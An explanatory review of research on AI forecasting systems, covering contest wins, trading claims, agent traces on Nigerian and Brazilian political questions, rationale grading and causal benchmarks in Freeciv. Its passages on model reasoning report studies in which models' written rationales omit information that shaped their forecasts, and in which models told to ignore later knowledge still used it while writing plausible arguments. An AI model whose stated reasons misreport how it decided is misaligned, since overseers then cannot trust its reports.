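An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. One question was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre development, and another was about the price of Brent crude oil. In the spring cup, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15%.

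The cup is a weaker test than the contest between professionals and bots. It has only about fifty questions, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. It also gives the most points to entrants who stay closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a bot that can check the news at any hour.

Rankings change a lot from one season to the next. Only two of the spring's ten best human entrants were in the top ten partway through the summer, and Preseen finished outside the top five. Even Telling the Future, whose writer works with Preseen, compares such rankings to "exhibition results".

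Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot. He estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This could mean that forecasting bots' performance comes mostly from their underlying language models, or that Liang was lucky. Luck is a less likely explanation because his bot was also leading a separate contest for AI systems at the time.

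### Why beating a crowd is stronger evidence

A model can achieve good raw accuracy by copying a market price, but it needs something extra to beat that price consistently. If a forecaster gives the correct probability *p* and the market gives *q*, then

expected improvement in Brier score = (*p* − *q*)².

Suppose the market puts the chance of a coalition's collapse at 38% and a forecaster correctly puts it at 50%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is better than the market's by 0.12² = 0.0144. A trader with the same information can pay 38 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the coalition collapses, for an average profit of 12 cents before fees. Someone who only copies the market price would not expect this profit.

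Trading can reward forecasting advantages too small to notice on a leaderboard, so Paleka and colleagues recommend that developers ideally test a finished forecasting system by having it trade for profit on live markets.

### Reported trading profits

The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Hindustan Times gives the total as $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The newspaper also reports that FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had increased a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi by 6% since June. A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his company was beating the stock market by 25%.

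These figures come from the companies themselves, which sell forecasts. Without a list of every trade, readers can't tell how much risk the traders took, whether people overruled the AI, or how much of the profit came from politics. FutureSearch's 6% covers only about three months, which is too short to establish much skill.

### Interest rate decisions

Interest rate decisions look like a good test of social modelling, because forecasters must predict what a committee of officials will do. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test, published in July 2026, that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve decisions. The test used past decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop the AI from using later information. The AI did about as well as the market.

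The AI's written reasons suggest that it may have matched the market largely by copying it. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it named Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which converts futures prices into probabilities. The *Financial Times* concluded that the system could not yet judge where the market was wrong.

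The market is hard to beat on Fed rate decisions. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which Kalshi also outperformed professional forecasters. When a market is this accurate, it may be sensible to rely on it, even for a system that understands the Fed's committee well.

Superforecasters seem to have outperformed markets in forecasting Federal Reserve rate decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which they were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%. The cut happened, but the differences in score are tiny. A forecast of 92% gets a Brier score of 0.0064 and one of 88% gets 0.0144. The Federal Reserve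 has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions, and one surprise could change the ranking.

### Speed and breadth of reading

A system that beat the market might have done so by reading more and acting sooner. If a party leader announces at noon that she is leaving a coalition, the first trader to read the announcement can profit by buying at the old price, without having to predict what she would do.

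Astral Codex Ten suggests that this advantage explains how AI systems could make large profits without clearly outperforming the best human forecasters. A human trader may need hours to find a mispriced market and several more to estimate the right probability, while an AI system can do the same work across hundreds of markets a week. Preseen's founder said that he could not repeat his Kalshi return because his AI had already taken the easy money and competitors with similar systems had arrived. His account suggests that the profits came more from finding neglected prices than from deeply understanding the people involved.

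Tournament winners also gather a lot of information. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot contest, runs several news and research services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle each question. Metaculus relays this description from the bot's developer but does not claim that these features caused the win.

Quick reading would also help a political strategist, for example by revealing a rival's trouble before anyone else noticed, but it is a different ability from knowing how the rival would respond to an offer. Researchers could separate the two by giving traders and models the same documents at the same time and checking whether the models still improved on the traders' price.

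### Picking the winner from a large field

The best result in a large field is usually partly due to luck. Before the parity claim, a superforecaster in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes this remark as a reason to discount an AI victory. The same caution applies to Cassi's narrow lead on market questions, because Cassi was the best of hundreds of entries.

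GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot contest with an average of 18.9 points per question, on a scale that compares each entrant with the others. If all 173 entrants had been equally skilled, with scores as uncertain as the winner's, the luckiest would have finished about 5 points per question above average. GreeneiBot2 was therefore almost certainly better than a typical bot, but it is much less clear whether it was better than the runner-up, which averaged 18.3.

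Metaculus reduces this problem by choosing the ten bots for its team by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer. A bot that did well on those questions by luck can't be expected to do as well on the shared ones. The near-tie between professionals and bots is therefore more convincing than a bot's first place in the cup.

Stories about trading overrepresent winners, because people who lose $35 rarely make the news. Turning $35 into $1.94 million, as Summer did, takes nearly 16 doublings. If 100,000 people started with $35 and kept betting everything on fair coin flips, we would expect one or two of them to win 16 times in a row. Summer's description of easy money suggests that he did something more skilful than this, but the size of his profit alone doesn't show that he did.

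### Many answers that depend on one event

The number of questions in a contest can also exaggerate how much evidence it provides. Suppose a tournament has 40 questions about a country whose government has a 50% chance of falling. Each event asked about has an 80% chance of happening if the government falls and a 20% chance if it survives. An honest forecaster who cannot tell whether the government will fall answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25.

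A gambler assumes that the government will fall and answers 80% to every question. If the government falls, the gambler's expected score is 0.16 (lower is better), well ahead of the honest forecaster's 0.25. If it survives, the gambler's expected score is 0.52. The gambler's average of 0.34 is worse than the honest forecaster's score, but a contest held once shows only one of the two outcomes. If one entrant bets on collapse and another on survival, one of them will nearly always beat every honest forecaster. That entrant will appear to have understood 40 political events after correctly guessing only whether the government would fall.

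Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". They say it is unclear whether current language models do this. But a model could get the same result unintentionally if its training left it overconfident about one important event. Trading profits can mislead in the same way if many contracts depend on a single war or election.

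Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and varying both the forecast dates and the outcome dates, so that one election can't affect every test. They also suggest reporting risk-adjusted returns, as is done in finance.

The most useful contest for assessing political strategy would also focus on politics. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has begun to collect suitable forecasts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities and reasons from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch's AI systems, alongside probabilities from experts and the Metaculus community. As the outcomes become known, researchers can compare the AI systems with political experts. But if many of the questions depend on the same American election, the comparison will contain far fewer independent tests than questions.

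## Examining the reasons behind forecasts

Bright Line Watch collects the AI systems' written reasons as well as their probabilities. These reasons could help explain a high score, because a model that understands politicians should be able to describe what they want and who can stop them.

However, a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose he gives an 80% chance that a minister will resign by June because he believes she is ill. She is healthy, but she resigns in May over a scandal, so his Brier score is an excellent 0.04. Another forecaster gives a 20% chance because he correctly judges that her allies will probably protect her. If one ally unexpectedly deserts her and she resigns, his score is a poor 0.64.

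Small language models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning in subjects where graders can check each step. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three such models on school mathematics, science and general knowledge. Depending on the model, 50 to 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The reasoning behind political forecasts is harder to grade, since nobody can prove, for example, that a minister's allies mattered more than a scandal.

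A model may also remember an outcome and then write a plausible argument for it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models about events covered by their training data and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written arguments contained no trace of later information. Yet these models' Brier scores were 0.097 better on events covered by their training data than on events after it ended. For the other models, the difference was 0.067.

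Another comparison makes it unlikely that the later events were simply harder to predict. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period, while GPT-5.1's ended earlier. The two models did about equally well on events that neither could have known about.

A search trace records the model's queries, the pages it opened and the notes it took. Graders who also have this trace can see whether the model overlooked an important fact or read it and left it out of its argument.

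### Four agents and a frozen web

FutureSearch's Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2) records these traces. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) used 1,417 questions written in October 2025 about events up to the end of December. The largest group, about 23%, concerned regulation and policy, and others covered diplomacy, court cases and the economy. FutureSearch saved an average of about 10,100 web pages per question. The agents searched these saved pages instead of the live web, so researchers could rerun any forecast with the same information.

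The four agents used Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta. Each got a simple prompt without forecasting advice and up to ten rounds of searching and reading. Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Opus 4.7 because newer models' training data may already include the answers, so their findings may not hold for the latest systems.

In a second experiment, the same models received research summaries from an earlier FutureSearch project and could not search. The table gives the Brier score, calibration error and discrimination for both experiments. Higher is better only for discrimination.

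| Model | Own research: Brier | Calibration error | Discrimination | Supplied research: Brier | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

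(Technical failures reduced Grok's own-research results to 1,300 questions.)

Based on these figures, a forecaster who predicted the overall frequency of "yes" for every question would have scored about 0.198. Opus improved on this by about a third, and its lead over each of the other agents was statistically significant.

Opus lost that lead when it could not search. Its score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, while Gemini's and Grok's improved slightly. Opus therefore seems to have led by finding better evidence rather than by interpreting the same evidence better. Research accounts for much of its accuracy, as it does for other systems that lost access to search.

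The models' scores still differed when they read identical summaries, so some used the evidence better than others. But some of these differences have little to do with politics. Gemini beat GPT-5.4 by 0.015, and 0.014 of that came from better calibration. A prompt with general forecasting tips also improved Gemini's score on the supplied research from 0.141 to 0.129, without adding any facts about the people or institutions involved.

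### What the expert reviewers found

To study reasoning errors, FutureSearch built a more accurate reference system. It used methods such as averaging several agents' forecasts, showing agents the forecasts for related questions, and correcting biases in the agents' rationales. On the 1,367 questions that every system completed, the reference system scored 0.119 and the Opus agent 0.130.

Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. These were roughly its least accurate 5% and the 5% where it trailed the reference system most. The experts considered most of the 130 good forecasts that had turned out badly. In 24, they found a significant error of judgement that an expert human would be unlikely to make. FutureSearch ran the agent again and kept only the cases where both runs made the same error.

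Some errors were in forecasting technique. The agent would show that an extreme version of an event was unlikely and then give too low a probability to a milder version. At other times it relied on base rates after the process behind them had changed, or reached a good estimate and then replaced it with a more cautious one.

In the remaining errors, the agent misjudged the incentives of political and business leaders, or whether they would carry out their stated plans. Liptay and colleagues call these the dominant failures, but do not report how many of the 24 errors were of this kind. The result still matters for whether forecasting accuracy indicates strategic ability, because the most accurate of the four agents made mistakes in the kind of social modelling that a strategist needs.

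### The Nigerian university strike

One question asked whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike that began between 15 October and 31 December 2025 and lasted at least seven days. The union had started a two-week warning strike on 13 October, two days too early to count. The Opus agent gave a 72% chance of a new strike and the reference system gave 30%, but no qualifying strike took place.

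The agent relied on the union's announced plan for an ultimatum, a warning strike and then an indefinite strike. It quoted the union's president, Chris Piwuna, as saying that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". It also argued that warning strikes had usually led to longer ones, as in 2022. The agent had information that the negotiators had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, but gave this little weight.

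The reference system gave more weight to the progress in negotiations. Its forecast also drew on a national labour federation's own four-week ultimatum to the government, which allowed the union's leaders to wait without appearing to back down. It took into account that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike, and that Nigerian universities close for Christmas. The union suspended its strike on 22 October and signed an agreement on 23 December that included a 40% pay rise.

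Recognising that the union's leaders had a dignified way to delay is social modelling. But a forecaster could learn about the usual grace period and the Christmas closure by studying past strikes, so the reference system's better forecast does not depend only on insight into the leaders.

Liptay and colleagues argue that the agent mistook a bargaining threat for a commitment. The trace shows that the agent had read that the union would meet again after the warning strike, but it left this condition out of its final argument. But Piwuna said the union would meet "to decide when to begin an indefinite and comprehensive strike action". This could mean that only the date was undecided, so the agent's reading was not absurd.

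The trace also contains a mistake that readers could have missed if they had seen only the final probability. The agent first wrote that the warning strike already satisfied the question because it had lasted seven days, but later noticed the starting date. If it had missed the date and answered 99%, and the union had then called another strike, the forecast would have earned a nearly perfect score.

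### The Brazilian circular economy bill

Another question was whether Brazil's Chamber of Deputies would approve a bill on the circular economy (the reuse and recycling of materials) between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Opus agent gave a probability of 30% and the reference system gave 70%. The chamber approved the bill on 29 October.

The agent's argument was mostly procedural. The chamber had repeatedly scheduled the bill in 2025 without voting on it, requests to separate it from an older bill were still pending, and industry representatives had called the current text a "legislative monster". The agent mentioned that the finance minister had named the bill a priority, but did not discuss why the government might want it passed that autumn.

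The reference system's explanation was that Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and a new environmental law would give the government something to present there. Its output described the summit as "an exceptionally strong political catalyst". A group of environmentalist legislators had also mentioned the bill in a document about the legacy the legislature should leave for the summit.

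In its first run, the agent made 17 searches, mostly for bill numbers and voting schedules, and none mentioned the COP30 summit or the climate. This looks like a failure of research. But in the second run the agent found information about COP30 and still gave only 35%, which suggests a failure of judgement too. The five-point increase from the first run could be chance, since repeated Opus forecasts on difficult questions typically varied by about eight points.

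The agent also misjudged how opposition to the bill had changed. On 24 September, the government, opposition parties and industry reached an agreement intended to resolve the complaints industry had made on 11 September. The agent read about the agreement but continued to treat the complaints as a major obstacle. A strategist who made the same mistake might waste concessions on people who had already agreed to support the bill.

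### Reasons for caution about the review

The reviewers' knowledge of the outcomes could have influenced their judgement. Anyone who sees a 72% forecast among a model's worst results can infer that the event did not happen. The reference system made its forecasts without knowing the outcomes, so Liptay and colleagues present it as a standard free of hindsight. But they used the outcomes to choose the questions, picking those on which the reference system beat the agent by the most. If the Nigerian union had called a new strike, the agent would have scored 0.08 and the reference system 0.49, and reviewers might have praised the agent for taking the threat seriously.

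They also reviewed only failures, and acknowledge that this misses forecasts that were right for the wrong reason. The 24 errors are 18% of the 130 forecasts, but nobody knows how many of the agent's correct forecasts involved similar errors. The number of errors about leaders may also partly reflect how many questions were about politics and policy.

Requiring the same error in two runs removes random slips, but not misjudgements that the reviewers made with hindsight. A repeated miss also does not prove bad reasoning. On 45% of 200 questions chosen for their difficulty, all eight runs of the Opus agent ended on the wrong side of 50%, but some of those events may have surprised everyone.

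FutureSearch sells forecasts and was studying its own reference system, so it had an interest in showing that the system reasoned better. The scores support that claim less than the case studies do. Across the whole benchmark, the reference system was no better than a plain average of four agent runs at distinguishing which events would happen (both had a discrimination of 0.081). Its advantage over this average came from calibration.

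Liptay and colleagues also compared the systems' written rationales, using a checklist of ten habits from the Good Judgment Project's training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, itself one of the models compared, ranked the habits by how prominent they were in each rationale. "Know power players", the habit closest to social modelling, was in the top three in 43.2% of the reference system's rationales and 33.6% of Opus's.

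That difference is probably an artefact of the ranking. Each rationale has only three top places, and "hunt for information" took one of them in 94.3% of Opus's rationales, compared with 38.0% of the reference system's. This left Opus fewer places for other habits. The experts attributed such differences to the layout of the reference system's rationales and left this habit and one other out of their main comparison. With those two excluded, power players took up 16.8% of the remaining top-three places for both systems.

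The reference system considered how its forecast might turn out wrong more often than Opus did, with this habit taking up 14.7% of its remaining places, compared with 4.8% of Opus's. The habit is useful to a strategist, but it applies equally well to a harvest forecast.

### Predicting accuracy from written reasons

Human forecasters' written reasons contain some evidence of their skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) used programs to predict from explanations on Good Judgment Open whether a forecaster was among the best 500 or the worst 500. The programs were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

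The better forecasters expressed more uncertainty, used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often and wrote more about the past. The weaker group used phrases such as "he will" more often. These features suggest careful use of evidence, but none requires an understanding of what a politician wants.

Zong and colleagues also tried to separate accurate from inaccurate forecasts by the same person, using financial analysts' estimates of company earnings. Their classifications were mostly 60 to 70% accurate. The more accurate forecasts contained fewer expressions of uncertainty, the opposite of the pattern among forecasters. A grader who always rewarded cautious language would therefore make mistakes.

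Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used GPT-4o to score 55,463 human rationales from the Good Judgment Project. GPT-4o rated each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each of 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning and confirmation bias. A score combining these ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season.

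The correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy (0.19² ≈ 0.036), partly because luck has a large effect on any single outcome. The combined score was also better at detecting weak forecasts than at picking out the best. GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of the tournament's events, but the method worked almost as well on questions from summer 2025, after that data ended.

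Analysing only the current situation without considering past cases, a pattern called "inside view", was among the strongest signs of a less accurate forecaster. This complicates the use of rationales to look for social modelling, because a rationale can discuss the actors at length and still be a sign of poor forecasting if the writer ignores how similar situations ended.

Human graders tended to give longer rationales higher ratings (a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of length), although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the automated score on the same rationales. This comparison favours GPT-4o, however, because it saw each forecaster's probability and the human raters did not. In a later study with different instructions, human ratings correlated slightly more strongly with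 the accuracy of single forecasts than the automated score did (0.19 compared with 0.16).

### Whether the stated reasons drive the forecast

Even convincing written reasoning may not describe how a model reached its forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained for forecasting. They removed news articles from the prompt one at a time and checked whether the forecast and the written reasoning changed together. In 23% of the cases where removing an article changed the forecast a lot, the reasoning did not change to match.

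The model's reasoning more often disclosed the influence of information that the researchers had added. When they inserted made-up evidence, the reasoning left this influence out in only 2.9% of cases. A grader who finds a suspicious source in the reasoning may therefore be able to trust that it affected the forecast, but cannot assume that the reasoning mentions every source that did.

Sarfati and colleagues also had a larger model from the same family answer before writing any reasoning. Its early answer was usually the same as the one it gave after reasoning, and reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. This weakens the case for treating a rationale as a record of how the model decided. The model could still have understood the actors, since it might have represented their aims internally before it wrote anything.

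Other systems seem to depend more on their written reasoning. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) describes a system that forecasts numerical series from past data and written reasoning. When the researchers changed a statement about how high the values would be, the forecast moved in the expected direction 97% of the time. But that statement was almost a forecast already. Changing a claim about a union leader's motives would be a harder test, because the model would have to work out what the new motive implied. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which altering a model's written reasoning often left its answer unchanged.

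### A scoring sheet that hides the outcome

Some researchers grade a forecaster's reasons by comparing them with what happened later. *WorldReasoner* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how many of the events that proved important appeared in the forecaster's reasoning. This rewards foresight but gives no credit for considering a serious possibility that did not occur. A forecaster in Nigeria would have been right to consider whether the Senate's mediation might fail, even though the two sides eventually agreed.

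A fairer grader would see the question, the date, the rationale and the search trace, but not the outcome or the model's name. The sheet below uses Karvetski and colleagues' 0-to-2 scale. Its item on past cases resembles the check in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) for whether a forecast refers to a base rate. The last two columns show how the Opus agent's two rationales might score.

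| Item | What earns 2 points | Strike | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Identifies who can take or block the decision | 2 | 1 |
| Incentives | Explains what they would gain or lose by acting before the deadline | 1 | 0 |
| Commitments | Separates what leaders say from what they are likely to do | 0 | 1 |
| Reactions | Works out how each side would respond to the other's next move | 1 | 0 |
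| Actor total | | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Evidence | Reports the important facts in the trace, including inconvenient ones | 1 | 1 |
| Past cases | Uses comparable cases and says how this one differs | 1 | 1 |
| Ways to be wrong | Names specific developments that would defeat the forecast | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | Gives a number that fits the reasons | 2 | 2 |
| General total | | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The strike rationale gets no points for commitments because it presents Piwuna's threat as a settled plan. The bill rationale gets no points for incentives because it doesn't address why the government would want a vote before the summit. Anyone who knows how the two cases ended can't grade the rationales blind, so these scores only illustrate the method.

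Graders should keep the two totals separate. A single total of 10 for the strike and 8 for the bill would hide that both rationales did equally well on general technique and differed only in their treatment of the actors. Graders should also keep the probability covered until they reach the last item and give no credit for length. Two people should grade each rationale independently, because even experienced forecasters in the Good Judgment Project often disagreed about quality.

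Graders should assess a random sample of forecasts, so that they see successes as well as failures, and should finish before the questions resolve. Researchers could later test whether the actor total predicts accuracy among rationales with the same general total. If it did for questions about leaders' decisions but not for questions about share prices, that would be evidence that social modelling contributes to forecasting accuracy.

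Repeated runs can help graders find careless mistakes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) reports that flawed steps tend to appear in only one of several attempts, while correct steps recur. But comparing runs would not have caught the errors in the two case studies, because the Opus agent made them twice.

The sheet grades the reasons a model wrote, which may not be its real ones, so a high actor total needs an experiment to support it. Researchers could remove every page about COP30 from the frozen collection and run the reference system on the Brazilian bill again. If its forecast stayed at 70%, the summit was probably not its real reason. Because forecasts vary by chance, they would need several runs with the pages and several without. If the standard deviation is eight points and there are eight runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of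 8 × √(2/8) = 4 points. A fall of ten points would therefore be fairly good evidence that the summit mattered, while a fall of three would not.

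## Conditional and causal questions

A forecaster with sound reasons may still be answering a question that doesn't help anyone choose an action. A strategist, like the leader with the troubled bill, needs a causal forecast, and a conditional one can mislead her.

The two forecasts can differ widely in an election. Suppose an economy has a 50% chance of being weak in an election year. A weak economy turns voters against the government and makes a slump more likely the following year. The opposition's slightly better policies would lower the chance of a slump by five percentage points.

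| | Weak economy | Strong economy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opposition wins | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a slump under the opposition | 55% | 5% |
| Chance of a slump under the government | 60% | 10% |

A forecaster who learns only that the opposition has won should infer that the economy was probably weak. The conditional forecast is

P(slump | opposition wins) = 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 5% = 45%.

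If the government wins, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, so the opposition looks far worse for the economy.

A donor deciding whom to support needs a causal forecast. Her money may change who wins, but it doesn't change the economy the winner inherits, so the chance that the economy is weak stays at 50%. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" means bringing an event about,

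P(slump | do(opposition wins)) = 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 5% = 30%.

The figure for a government victory is 35%. A donor who wants to avoid a slump should therefore support the opposition, but the conditional forecasts would lead her to support the government.

### Why outcomes rarely settle causal questions

If the government wins the election, nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened under the opposition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds that a forecast can affect which condition occurs. For example, a newspaper that publishes the 45% figure could frighten voters into keeping the government, which would leave the forecast about the opposition untested.

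The problem remains even if the opposition wins. Over many elections like this one, a slump follows 45% of opposition victories, because most of them happen in weak economies. A forecaster who says 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.248. One who gives the correct causal answer of 30% has an expected score of 0.248 + 0.15² = 0.270, which is worse. A benchmark that scores "if" questions whenever the condition happens to come true therefore penalises the answer the donor needs.

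Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a forecaster can build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the example, asking separately about weak and strong economies and weighting the answers equally gives exactly 30% and 35%. Ten yes-or-no background factors would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through but feasible for a model. The method works only if the list includes every important factor that affects both the election and the economy. At least one company does something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has studied how well it works.

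FutureSearch sells separate functions for the two kinds of forecast. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use one for events outside their control and the other for their own choices, such as how much to fund a project. The function for choices relies on explicit assumptions about the intervention, so its forecasts can be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

### Weak results on conditional questions

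Models have struggled even with ordinary conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. They seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the models have since improved. But the researchers still thought that models were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and were preparing a new test.

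Researchers can find some errors before any outcome is known, because related probabilities must be consistent with each other. In the election example, the opposition has a 50% chance of winning, so the overall chance of a slump must be 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 20% = 32.5%. If a model gives the same three figures but an overall chance of 50%, its forecasts are inconsistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed tests that compare a model's answers to logically related questions.

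A model can give consistent forecasts that are wrong or that answer the wrong question. In this example, the causal forecasts of 30% and 35% also average 32.5%, so they would pass the check as conditional forecasts.

### ForecastBench-Sim

Unlike history, a computer game can be replayed from the same position with one thing changed. Before today's language models existed, IARPA, the agency behind the Good Judgment Project's tournament, ran a programme called FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) to develop and test methods for judging what would have happened in different circumstances.

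In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), all of the Forecasting Research Institute, use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology, make treaties and fight. Their program plays a game for 60 turns and then writes a report on each civilisation's government, money, cities, technology and army, with maps and a history. In one report, a civilisation called Komi has 19 cities and 261 gold, and two of its four rivals have lost all their territory. One question is whether Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The program then continues the game and scores the models' forecasts. Models can't search the web or see a crowd forecast, so a good score can't come from either source.

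The main test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 such worlds, with horizons from turn 90 to turn 270. Lee and colleagues highlight nine models, whose Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. All nine answered questions about facts already in the report almost perfectly, so misreading the report does not explain their errors.

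Across 30 models, scores on the binary questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Across 31 models, their rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, was 0.48. The simulated questions therefore seem to have as much in common with general ability as with real-world forecasting. Both correlations concern ordinary forecasts, so they do not show whether models that forecast well can also predict the effects of an action.

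### The two interventions and the placebo

To test causal forecasts, Lee and colleagues copied saved games at turn 60, changed one thing and let the games continue. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast before learning of the change and another afterwards, and both were compared with what happened in the altered game. They report each model's "intervention gain", which is positive if the second forecast was closer.

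All nine models had small positive average gains, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. If the gain is a difference in Brier scores, as seems likely, a model that raised its forecast from 30% to 34% for an event that then happened would gain 0.49 − 0.436 = 0.054.

Some of the gain may also come from simple arithmetic. If the question is whether a treasury will exceed a certain amount, a model can raise its forecast when given the information about the extra 500 gold, without accounting for how anyone will spend it or how the neighbours will react.

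Lee and colleagues ran a placebo control on another model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, to test whether conditional wording alone would change its score. Opus scored 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the condition described no real change. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. They reasonably conclude that the wording alone does not explain the change.

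A score of 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so the placebo result is not evidence that Opus understood the intervention. The altered games may have been harder to predict, or Opus may have misjudged what a republic would do. The positive gains do not help resolve this, because the paper reports them for nine models and Opus 4.5 was not one of them.

Lee and colleagues describe the intervention tests as demonstrations rather than a full benchmark. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, so forecasting them may not require the skills needed against adaptive, human-like opponents. A human rival who learned that Komi had received 500 gold might attack before Komi could spend it, spread a rumour about its source, or offer an alliance in return for a share.

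### A larger test with placebos

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test in Freeciv, with 475 worlds and eleven kinds of edit, such as changes to a civilisation's money, its attitude to a neighbour or its ruler's personality. For each edit, the program also replays the game without the change, and again with a placebo edit that should make little or no difference. Several personality traits had little or no effect in the original game, so Li and colleagues modified Freeciv to make the traits affect the computer players' behaviour.

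They measure predictions of an edit's effect with a score called capture:

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects).

Suppose an edit leaves a civilisation with four more cities than it would otherwise have had. A model scores 1 if it predicts four extra cities, 0 if it predicts no effect, and 1 − 6/4 = −0.5 if it predicts ten.

All eleven language models scored below zero in the main setting, so they would have done better to predict that the edits changed nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine of the eleven fell below −0.3. Most models were better than chance at predicting whether an effect would be positive or negative, but they often greatly exaggerated its size. They also changed their forecasts about as much after placebos as after real edits, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed its forecasts 2% more after placebos.

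Li and colleagues' published scores imply that the models' accuracy on ordinary quantity questions was more closely related to capture (rank correlation about 0.75) than to predicting the direction of an effect (about 0.27). A general index of AI ability correlated with capture about as strongly (also about 0.75), so the forecasting scores added no obvious information about capture beyond that index. All three correlations are rough because they are based on only eleven models.

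The difference between forecasting and social modelling was clearer in a test of whether models could infer rulers' personalities. The models used the history of the game to rank civilisations by traits such as aggression and interest in trade. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the two best forecasters of quantities, did no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast quantities less accurately but did best on personalities. The game gave only weak evidence of these traits, so even a privileged observer made many mistakes, but Sol's result suggests that the history contained some useful information about them.

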